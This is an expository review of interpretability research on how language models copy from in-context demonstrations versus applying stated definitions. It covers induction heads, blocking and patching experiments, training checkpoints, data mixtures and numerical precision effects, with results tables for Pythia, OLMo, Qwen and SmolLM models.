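Exact matching misses some opportunities to copy. For example, the tokenizer has separate tokens for "National" with and without a leading space, but their initial vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.84, so a head might treat them as nearly the same word. The researchers trained another model, leaving out a token whenever it and the token before it both had a similarity above 0.3 to the corresponding tokens in an earlier pair. This excluded 52.5% of the tokens and reduced copying accuracy by 89% compared with the ordinary model. The top ten heads' average induction score fell only slightly further, from 0.40 to 0.36, according to the paper's earlier version.

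| | Ordinary | HAPAX | Stricter mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens excluded | 0% | 31.7% | 52.5% |
| Average accuracy, usual prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% | 10.9% |
| Average accuracy, answer kept out | 15.1% | 22.1% | 12.8% |
| Country capitals, usual prompts | 29.6% | 42.3% | 29.1% |
| Plurals, usual prompts | 63.9% | 76.6% | 23.4% |
| Sentiment, usual prompts | 64.6% | 17.4% | 0.0% |

With the answer kept out, the two models differed significantly on 26 tasks. The stricter model did better than the ordinary one on 16 of them, but its average accuracy was lower because it won many tasks by small margins and lost others by large ones. The number of tasks won is therefore a misleading way to compare them.

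Şahin and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter mask probably removes useful signals unrelated to copying. For example, singular and plural forms may have similar vectors, so the mask may have hidden many of the examples from which a model learns plurals. The model still scored 29.1% on country capitals even though it could hardly copy random sequences at all, which suggests that some ability to use demonstrations survives when copying is very weak.

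### Changing the loss and changing the text

HAPAX supports a causal claim about attention, because fewer heads learned to attend to the token after an earlier copy of the current one when copying no longer reduced the training loss. The random-mask control makes it unlikely that copying declined because there were fewer training tokens, but the reported comparison with that control covers only copying accuracy, not induction scores.

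The HAPAX model and the model it is compared with received the same repeated names, phrases and formatting as input, and the HAPAX model could use them to predict other tokens. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show what would happen if the text itself contained less repetition. Heads would have fewer matches to attend to during training on such text, which would probably differ in subject and style too.

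The attention scores come from random tokens, and the comparison on the 34 tasks measures accuracy, so together they don't show which parts of a demonstration the HAPAX model attends to. The researchers have released the checkpoints, so others could run both models on the sentiment prompt and compare their heads' attention weights at position 34. Because some HAPAX heads suppress the tokens they attend to, the comparison should also include each head's direct logit attribution.

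### A head that specialises in code

Researchers can also look for effects of the data inside a single model, by testing which heads matter most for each kind of text. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, did this in a two-layer, attention-only transformer trained on part of the Pile. Their refined local learning coefficient measures how much the loss on a chosen kind of text rises when the weights of one component, such as a head, change slightly. They estimate it as

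$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell(w)] - \ell(w^*)\right)$$

where $\ell(w^*)$ is the loss with the trained weights, $\mathbb{E}[\ell(w)]$ is the average loss over nearby settings of the component's weights, and $n\beta$ is a scaling factor. Suppose the factor is 100 and the loss on code is 2.00. If small changes to one head raise that loss to 2.12 on average, its coefficient is 12. A head whose changes raise it only to 2.07 has a coefficient of 7, so the loss on code is less sensitive to that head's weights.

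The model had two induction heads in its second layer, with nearly the same coefficients on the training text. On code from GitHub, one had a clearly higher coefficient. To check this result, George Wang and colleagues removed each head and looked at the tokens whose loss rose most. For the head with the higher coefficient on code, these tokens more often involved punctuation and special characters. The other head's tokens had less to do with syntax.

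An average induction score could easily miss this difference because it treats a repeated bracket and a repeated name alike. The difference also suggests that the format of a prompt's demonstrations might affect which induction heads matter. The sentiment prompt uses many colons and line breaks, so the head that specialises in syntax might contribute more there than it would if the same demonstrations were written as ordinary sentences.

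George Wang and colleagues varied the text when they measured the heads, not when they trained the model, so they can't say whether code in the training data caused the specialisation. They suggest only that code may have shaped the head. Their estimate assumes that training has reached a local minimum of the loss, which is hard to verify. They don't claim that its values are accurate in transformers, but they have some confidence in its ranking of heads.

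To test whether training on code causes the specialisation, a researcher could train several models with different shares of code, following the same precautions as for small models, and score their heads on fixed prompts. If code is the cause, models trained without it should have no induction head with the same preference for syntax. Comparing the models' accuracy on code wouldn't be enough, because a model could predict code better for many reasons unrelated to induction heads.

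### Attention after fine-tuning on a benchmark

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller dataset, allows a simpler comparison. The researcher can examine the same heads before and after, without having to match heads between separately trained models. In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Pythia-410M for two passes through GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and compared its attention on three randomly chosen problems.

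Before fine-tuning, the model spread its attention over many tokens in the current problem, with some on the example before it. Fine-tuning increased attention to the tokens that had already received the most and reduced it for the rest. Attention to the earlier example almost disappeared. Most of the change happened in the first steps of fine-tuning. The tokens that gained attention were usually informative.

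This evidence is limited. Zawalski and colleagues judged the change by eye from plots of three problems, though they say that other runs and samples behaved the same way. They call the plots attention patterns in the text but "token saliency maps" in the caption, and they don't explain how they combined the heads and layers. If the plots show averages, a few heads could still have read the earlier example closely. They also didn't compare attention after fine-tuning on a different dataset, so the sharpening might result from fine-tuning in general.

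Their main results concern output probabilities, not attention. They measured each text's average log-probability first alone and then after another text from the same dataset. Their contamination score is the percentage of texts whose average log-probability falls when the other text is added. Scores above 80% usually meant that the model had trained on the dataset or on very similar text, and scores below 60% usually meant that it had not. When they fine-tuned four models on individual datasets, the scores rose above 90%.

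These scores fit the idea that a model makes less use of examples from a dataset it has already been trained on, but they don't show that reduced attention is the reason. The model might attend to an example as much as before and use it badly. To find out, a researcher could block attention to the example before and after fine-tuning and measure the log-probability each time. If fine-tuning makes the model ignore the example, blocking should have a much smaller effect afterwards. If the example now makes the prediction worse, blocking it should raise the log-probability.

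The contamination score can also help when comparing open models whose training data is secret. Qwen 2.5's score was 100% on GSM8K's training problems, which its developers had deliberately included in its training data. Its score was 27% on the test problems, after the developers had removed training questions that overlapped heavily with the test set. If one model attends to demonstrations from a public benchmark much less than another does, a researcher should check the contamination scores before attributing the difference to the models' design. Repeating the comparison with newly written demonstrations would also help, because neither model could have seen them in training.

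## A worked analysis of copying an example versus applying a stated rule

On many prompts, a model that copies from a similar demonstration gives the same answer as one that applies a rule. Yang and colleagues built a task in which the two methods give different answers. They used it to compare fully trained models, repeated the same measurements during training, and then changed the training text to see what would make a model stop copying.

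### The made-up-word task

A shortened version of one of their prompts looks like this:

```
many pab = pab-nak
big one zud = zud-or-um
small dap = dap-il
small many vok = vok-il-nak
one fen = fen-um
big trum = trum-or
small one gib = gib-il-um
big many wug =
```

Four lines show a single ending each and serve as definitions: "small" adds -il, "big" adds -or, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak. Three lines show combinations. The test item uses the fourth combination, "big many", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak". The closest demonstration is "big one zud", which also contains "big", and copying its endings gives "wug-or-um".

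Each full prompt contains 14 demonstrations, two of each kind, in random order. The words, endings and missing combination change from prompt to prompt, so a model can't have memorised the answer.

The margin compares the probabilities of the correct and copied forms, and P(copy) expresses the same comparison as a share:

$$m = \log p_{\text{correct}} - \log p_{\text{copied}} \qquad\qquad P(\text{copy}) = \frac{p_{\text{copied}}}{p_{\text{copied}} + p_{\text{correct}}}$$

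If a model gives "wug-or-um" a probability of 0.08 and "wug-or-nak" 0.02, P(copy) is 0.80 and the margin is −1.39. Neither measure accounts for the other 90% of the probability. Yang and colleagues therefore also recorded how often the correct form ranked first among the four possible combinations, where chance is 25%. They also recorded how often the model wrote the correct form without being given any candidates.

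To find which token drives the choice, they blocked attention from the answer position to one of two spans. The first is the closest ending, the "-um" in the "big one" demonstrations. The second is the requested value, the word "many" in the test item. $D$ is the difference between the sizes of the two effects, averaged over $n$ prompts:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big|\Delta_{\text{closest ending}}\, m_i\big| - \big|\Delta_{\text{requested value}}\, m_i\big|\Big)$$

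Suppose the margin on one prompt is −2. Blocking the closest ending raises it to +3, and blocking the requested value lowers it to −4. The effects have sizes 5 and 2, so this prompt contributes +3 to the average. $D$ is positive when the closest ending influences the margin more than the requested value does, and negative when it influences the margin less. Because the formula discards the signs of the effects, readers need the two changes as well as $D$ to see whether each block raised or lowered the margin.

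### Two models with opposite results

After fixing their first analyses, Yang and colleagues repeated the blocking test on 320 new prompts per model. The table shows the results for one model that copies and one that applies the definitions. Pythia-1.4B's figure for the requested value can be calculated from the other two.

| | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| P(copy) | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Change in margin, closest ending blocked | +5.33 | +0.87 |
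| Change in margin, requested value blocked | −2.06 | −10.41 |
| Change in margin, unrelated lines blocked | +0.24 | +0.05 |
| $D$ | +3.27 | −9.54 |

Blocking "many" lowered Qwen3-8B's margin from +8.89 on the full prompt to about −1.5, so the model then favoured the copied answer. In Pythia-2.8B, another of the copying models, blocking the closest ending raised the margin from −2.1 to +2.6. Each model therefore had some information supporting the answer it didn't normally give.

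Some of the 10.41 drop from blocking "many" may be general damage from hiding a word in the test item. Blocking the other word, "big", lowered Qwen3-8B's margin by 2.96, even though both candidates have the right ending for "big". The drop from blocking "many" is more than three times as large. It may also miss part of the effect of "many", because information about the word can still arrive through the position of "wug".

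Deleting text gave similar results. Removing the two "big one" lines raised Pythia-1.4B's margin by 3.20 and lowered Qwen3-8B's by 0.19. Removing two unrelated lines lowered Pythia's margin by 0.13 and Qwen's by 0.50.

### Three groups among 17 models

Yang and colleagues sorted 17 models by P(copy), with cut-offs at 0.70 and 0.30.

| Group | Models | P(copy) | Correct form ranked first | Correct form written |
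|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly copy | 6 | 0.73–0.91 | 1–12% | 0–5% |
| In between | 3 | 0.49–0.58 | 11–34% | 1–6% |
| Mostly apply the definitions | 8 | 0.00–0.21 | 69–100% | 30–93% |

Model size doesn't explain the groups, since Pythia-12B had a P(copy) of 0.80 and Qwen3-1.7B had 0.09. The researchers had predicted the sign of $D$ for nine models, positive for the copying models and negative for the others, and all nine predictions were correct in the repeat test. But five of the six copying models belong to the Pythia family, so the copying group mostly reflects one way of training a model.

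Whether a model is classed as a copier also depends on the format. When the researchers replaced the made-up words with short codes, the six models they tested kept the same order. But P(copy) fell to 0.55 for Pythia-1.4B and to 0.38 for Pythia-2.8B, which had been a copier on the original task and now favoured the correct answer.

Another version used real noun endings from Southern Quechua, and the models again came out in broadly the same order when each ending was a separate token. In standard spelling, the tokenizer often merged the end of a noun with its first ending, and eight of the ten models ranked the correct form first on only 1–10% of prompts. The models also didn't consistently favour the demonstration that shared the first attribute over the one that shared the second, which complicates the idea that they copy the closest example. They seem biased towards any form in the prompt.

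### Reading the requested value without building the answer

Blocking shows that Pythia models depend less on "many", but it doesn't show whether they can use the word at all. To test this, Yang and colleagues patched its internal vector into other runs. If the test item is "small one", for example, they can replace the vector at "one" with the vector from a run that has "many" in that position. The model should then write the form for "small many", a combination that the prompt shows on another word. If the test item is "big one", the same replacement should make the model write the form for "big many", which the prompt never shows.

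When the prompt showed the new combination, the Pythia models wrote the full form in 59–69% of cases, and the models that apply definitions did so in 85–100%. When the prompt never showed it, the Pythia models succeeded in at most 8%, compared with 26% for OLMo-2-7B and 91% for Qwen3-8B. The Pythia models can therefore use the requested value, but they need a finished form to copy.

The strict scoring required the model to get the word and both endings right. When the researchers counted only the requested ending, the rates for three Pythia models on combinations never shown rose to 11%, 31% and 19%. They also patched every model after layer 4, which they chose based on a search in Pythia-1.4B. In a later sweep, the best layer ranged from 0 to 14, so the results may understate what some models can do.

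### Silencing five heads

The researchers next looked for heads responsible for each answer. They used direct logit attribution to select the five heads that pushed hardest towards the copied form and the five that pushed hardest towards the correct one. They selected the heads on one set of prompts and silenced them on another, then repeated the procedure with the sets swapped.

Silencing the copy-favouring heads raised the margin by 0.7 to 2.0 nats in Pythia-1.4B, Qwen3-1.7B and several OLMo-2-7B checkpoints, but by only 0.06 nats in Qwen3-8B. Silencing the other five heads lowered it by 0.4 to 1.2 nats. These effects are much smaller than the largest blocking effects in the two example models, which were 5.33 and 10.41 nats. In every model, silencing five heads produced less than half of the matching blocking effect with at least one of the two choices of prompt set. In Pythia-1.4B, silencing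 the copy-favouring heads had a clearly larger effect than silencing random heads from the same layers with only one of the two choices.

This is evidence against a small set of heads controlling the answer, at least among heads that act directly on it, but it doesn't exclude a larger set or heads that work through later layers. In OLMo-2-7B, the copy-favouring heads' direct contribution had fallen below 0.10 nats by 336 billion tokens of training, yet silencing them had as large an effect at 1,049 billion tokens as at 168 billion. Much of their later influence was probably indirect, and direct logit attribution can't detect indirect effects.

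A separate test weakened the copying heads in a Pythia model. The researchers took the 16 heads with the highest induction scores and replaced their outputs at the answer position with outputs from other prompts. In Pythia-2.8B, accuracy at choosing the next ending, with the preceding tokens supplied, rose from 18% to 49%. But the model still wrote the whole missing form on only 11% of prompts, up from 5%, and its success at writing combinations shown in the prompt fell from 81% to 56%.

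### When control switches during training

Yang and colleagues also measured the checkpoints of 17 training runs, only some of which produced models in the first comparison. They use the term "switch of control" for the change in $D$ from positive to negative. In OLMo-2-7B, the run with the most checkpoints, the switch happened between 336 and 630 billion training tokens.

| Tokens of training | What OLMo-2-7B could do |
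|---|---|
| 11 billion | Begin its answer with the new word (85% of prompts) |
| 76 billion | Give the right ending for the first attribute alone (70%) |
| 224 billion | Write combinations shown in the prompt (50%) |
| 338 billion | Give the right ending for the second attribute alone (70%) |
| 336–630 billion | Control switches to the requested value |
| 1.5–1.8 trillion | Rank the missing form first more often than chance |
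| 3.6 trillion | Write the missing form (15%) |

All the dates except the one for the switch come from curves fitted to the checkpoints. The date for accuracy is a range because two sets of prompts gave different estimates, 1.46 and 1.79 trillion tokens.

The long gap between control and accuracy depends partly on the measure of success. P(copy) first fell below 0.5 at 630 billion tokens, the checkpoint where $D$ first turned negative. By then, the correct form scored about as well as the copied one but ranked first on fewer than a quarter of prompts, so one of the other two combinations probably often ranked above it. The model may have begun to follow "many" but copied from the "small many" demonstration, which would favour "wug-il-nak". In that case, it would have changed which example it copied before it learned to combine the definitions.

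Seven of the 17 runs ended with accuracy above chance. For six of them, the table shows the first checkpoint at which the run passed each threshold. The seventh, Marin-8B, had already passed all three at its first public checkpoint.

| Run | $D$ below 0 | P(copy) below 0.5 | Accuracy above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 630 billion | 630 billion | 1.7 trillion |
| OLMo-3-7B | 600 billion | 1.3 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
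| Comma-v0.1-1T | 545 billion | 818 billion | 818 billion |
| OLMo-2-13B | 336 billion | 2.5 trillion | 2.5 trillion |
| SmolLM3-3B | 1.9 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 4.1 trillion |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 838 billion | 838 billion | 2.0 trillion |

Only the first three runs met all six of the researchers' criteria for the order of events. In OLMo-2-13B, $D$ turned negative, became positive again at 630 billion tokens, and then turned negative a second time. In SmolLM3-3B, the closest ending later regained more than 80% of its greatest influence. OLMo-7B-0424 broke the order most clearly, because its fitted accuracy passed chance at 1.6 trillion tokens, while its $D$ stayed near zero until 2.3 trillion.

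The order was also unclear in OLMo-2-7B when the task used codes. Accuracy passed chance at 143 billion tokens and the switch came at 168 billion, too close together to say which came first.

None of the ten runs that ended below chance kept a negative $D$. The Pythia runs stopped at 300 billion tokens, before the point where OLMo-2-7B switched, so the finished Pythia models may copy partly because their training was short. But more training isn't always enough, since OLMoE-1B-7B had not switched after 5 trillion tokens.

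### A fine-tuning test that did not reproduce the order

If control has to switch before a model can answer correctly, the switch should also come first when a copying model learns the task directly. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on prompts that asked for the missing combination and predicted that $D$ would turn negative at least 250 steps before accuracy rose above chance.

Both changes had already happened by the first evaluation, at step 250. With evaluations every ten steps, accuracy rose above chance at step 10 or 20 and $D$ turned negative at step 20 in both runs. The model learned to use the requested value while still responding to the example. The requested value's effect grew from about 2 nats to more than 20, and the closest ending's effect stayed between 2.3 and 7.6 nats.

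A third run trained the model only on requests for combinations that the prompt already showed. At step 250, the closest-ending effect was about 31 nats and $D$ was +21, so the model depended much more on the example than before. By step 500, $D$ was negative and the model ranked the missing form first on half of the prompts, although it had never been trained to produce one. The task therefore does not require the order seen in pretraining, and a model can copy more heavily for a time before it reaches the right answer.

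### Whether attention weights track the switch

Yang and colleagues state that blocking tracks the change during training and raw attention weights do not. The appendix they cite describes selected heads' direct contributions and the effects of silencing those heads, but it contains no measurements of attention weights. The relevant evidence is in a short paragraph in another appendix.

The researchers compared the answer position's attention to the ending in the relevant definition with its attention to the closest ending. In the example, these endings are "-nak" in "pab-nak" and "-um" in "zud-or-um". The measure separated copying models from the others with an AUC of 0.814 (95% interval 0.59 to 1.00), where chance is 0.5. This was below the 0.90 threshold the researchers had set in advance. None of their three predictions about attention held, and no training run showed the increase they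 expected.

These results support the narrower claim that this ratio did not track the switch, though it still carried some information about which models copy. The ratio also compares different tokens from the blocking test, which used the word "many" in the test item instead of the ending in its definition. A like-for-like test would follow each head's attention to "many" and to "-um" across the checkpoints.

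The attention of a well-chosen head can change sharply as a model's behaviour changes. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) examines sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Early in training, Pythia models temporarily favour the repeated name, "John". In the 160-million-parameter model, accuracy at choosing between the two names fell to 31.7% at step 2,000 and later recovered.

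They replaced each head's output in the finished model with an average and selected the head whose replacement most reduced the preference for the correct name. They then examined that head at earlier points in training. Its attention from the answer position to the second "John" was 0.0088 when accuracy was lowest, 0.849 a thousand steps later and 0.934 at the end. Over the same period, its direct effect on the logit of "John" went from −0.034 to −1.338 and then −6.22.

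To check that the head's training mattered, Dahiya and Blondin copied its final parameters into the early checkpoint and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose from 31.7% to 68.7%. This gain is larger than any from silencing copy-favouring heads on the made-up words, perhaps because "Mary" is already in the prompt and the model only has to give it a higher probability than "John".

Even for this kind of head, attention can fall while the effect grows. In the 410-million-parameter model, the selected head's attention to the second name fell from 0.722 soon after the low point to 0.336 at the end of training, while its direct effect on the name's logit strengthened from −0.246 to −2.10. Someone who tracked only the attention weight would have concluded that the head was becoming less important.

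### Changing the training text

To test what causes a model to stop copying, Yang and colleagues trained intermediate checkpoints of two SmolLM2 models for about a billion more tokens each on different data mixtures. Within each comparison, they kept the starting checkpoint and training schedule the same.

In one mixture, 3% of the text was synthetic documents containing definitions of endings, followed by requests for combinations and the answers. Their format resembled the test's, but the words, endings and templates were different. Other mixtures contained passages from real text in which a term is defined and later used. The table gives ranges for the smaller model, which had two runs per condition.

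| Model and further training | P(copy) | Missing form written |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B, ordinary text | about 0.84 | 1.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, passages with definitions | about 0.84 | 1.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, 3% synthetic documents | 0.006 | 99.4% |
| SmolLM2-360M, 3% synthetic, answer combination not shown | 0.13–0.27 | 71–84% |
| SmolLM2-360M, 3% synthetic, every combination shown | 0.19–0.27 | 65–77% |
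| SmolLM2-360M, attention penalty | 0.56–0.57 | 0% |

With the synthetic documents, the larger model already wrote the missing form on 56% of prompts after 50 million tokens, and $D$ had turned negative. Passages that merely contained definitions had no such effect, even when the researchers added a dictionary-style prefix.

In the smaller model, documents that showed every requested combination on another word worked about as well as documents that left one out, so training didn't need to include unseen combinations. Both kinds of document made the model answer questions using temporary definitions. But they differ from the real passages in several other ways, including their close resemblance to the test, so the experiments can't show which difference mattered most.

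The researchers used an attention penalty to test directly whether a high weight on the copied ending prevents the right answer. They selected ten heads in SmolLM2-360M that favoured the copied form and penalised their attention from the answer position to the closest ending. The heads' attention to that ending fell from 0.310 and 0.341 in the two runs to 0.008 and 0.006, but the models still slightly favoured the copied form and never wrote the correct one. With the same penalty on ten random heads, the model behaved as it did under ordinary training.

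Yang and colleagues describe the copy route as closed in this experiment, but their measurements suggest that it was only partly closed. $D$ remained at +1.01 and +1.60, so blocking the closest ending in every head still changed the margin by at least 1 nat on average, and other heads must still have been reading it. Low attention in the selected heads is therefore weak evidence that the model no longer uses a token. Even a complete block might not have been enough, since the induction-head test suggests that a model can stop copying and still be unable to build the missing form.

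### What carried over to other tasks

The researchers also gave five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters a small amount of extra training on the synthetic documents. The models then wrote the missing form on 91–100% of prompts, up from 4–94%. The improvement didn't extend to other tasks that require combining rules. One version of Llama-3.1-8B gained 12 percentage points on one such test but lost 7 on another, and OLMo-2-7B lost 17 to 22 points on that second test.

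Another kind of training text, short exercises that a language model rewrote from real passages, improved a different skill. Each exercise could be answered only from definitions or labels given in it. For example, one exercise labels two passages "VENTRIX" and "HOLPREN" and asks for the label of a third. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B on 57 million tokens of these exercises and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on the original passages.

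They then tested both on classification prompts whose labels were made-up symbols. The exercises raised accuracy by 17.6 percentage points on question types, 17.2 on encyclopedia topics and 3.7 on Yahoo questions. They also raised accuracy when the researchers swapped the labels' usual meanings. None of these datasets or labels had appeared in the exercises, so the gains are good evidence of transfer to prompts with unfamiliar labels.

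The transfer was still narrow. Performance on the made-up-word task didn't change, and some tests of reasoning about relations got worse, one by 5.3 points. By contrast, the synthetic documents nearly eliminated copying on the made-up words but reduced SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy with exchanged labels by 3.2 points on sentiment and 1.5 on news topics. Reports that a training mixture makes a model "use its prompt better" should therefore specify the kind of prompt.

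### Effects that depend on numerical precision

The results for Pythia-1.4B in the first table are too large. They come from runs in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. When Yang and colleagues repeated the measurements in the more precise float32 format, the Pythia models' values of $D$ fell considerably.

| Model | $D$ in bfloat16 | $D$ in float32 |
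|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | +3.3 | +2.4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | +2.4 | +2.1 |
| Pythia-12B | +3.7 | +1.9 |

No model changed group and no sign changed between bfloat16 and float32. In the OLMo models, $D$ moved by at most 0.25 nats. But Pythia-12B seemed to depend on the closest ending more than Pythia-1.4B did in bfloat16, and less in float32. Two models also failed a control in bfloat16, because blocking unrelated lines seemed to change the margin slightly too much, but passed it in float32.

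Running prompts in batches can add to the error. On 50 prompts for Pythia-1.4B, scores from padded batches and from single prompts differed by up to 2.6 nats in bfloat16 and by less than 0.001 in float32. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) describes a similar problem in Qwen3-4B, where answer scores in bfloat16 move in steps of 0.125. Switching from single prompts to batches of eight shifted those scores by a median of 0.25 and by as much as 1.75. On a single prompt, an intervention that changes the margin by 0.2 would be hard to distinguish from such shifts.

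The "eager" mode that returns attention weights rounds its intermediate results differently from fused kernels. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, compared the two in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In float32, every logit agreed to within 0.0001. In bfloat16, the largest difference across the vocabulary averaged 2.08, and the top-ranked token changed on 8.0% of prompts. The margin between two particular tokens will usually change by less than this largest difference, but anyone who reads attention in one mode and measures blocking effects in the other is still comparing slightly different computations. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that bfloat16 outputs can also vary with the number and type of GPUs.

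The simplest precaution is to run both the normal and the blocked prompt in float32, in the same mode and with the same batch size. If memory doesn't allow that, repeating a sample of the prompts in float32 shows how large the error is.

### Dates that depend on the prompts

Head-level results can also change with the prompts used to select the heads. At 630 billion tokens, the five heads in OLMo-2-7B that favoured the correct answer contributed more than the five copy-favouring heads for the first time, which seemed to match the switch found by blocking. When Yang and colleagues swapped the prompts used for selection and measurement, this crossover moved to 1.68 trillion tokens. The blocking result was much steadier, and on new prompts the switch fell in the same interval in 99.9% of random resamples.

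Part of the instability comes from selecting different heads. The researchers measured the overlap between two selections with the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. The Pythia selections ranged from 0.25 to 0.67. For sets of five heads, 0.25 means two shared heads (2/8) and 0.67 means four (4/6). The researchers also reselected the heads at every checkpoint, so a jump in the curve could come from a change in the set or from a change in what the heads do.

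Larger searches for the components behind a behaviour have the same problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) drew repeated random samples from the same data and found that the resulting sets of connections had an average Jaccard index of only 0.561. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) proposes a more stable search method and recommends analysing each prompt template separately, because different templates activate different connections. A study of checkpoints would therefore need to repeat the selection on several sets of prompts and report the range of dates. Following one fixed set of heads alongside the reselected ones would show whether the heads themselves changed.
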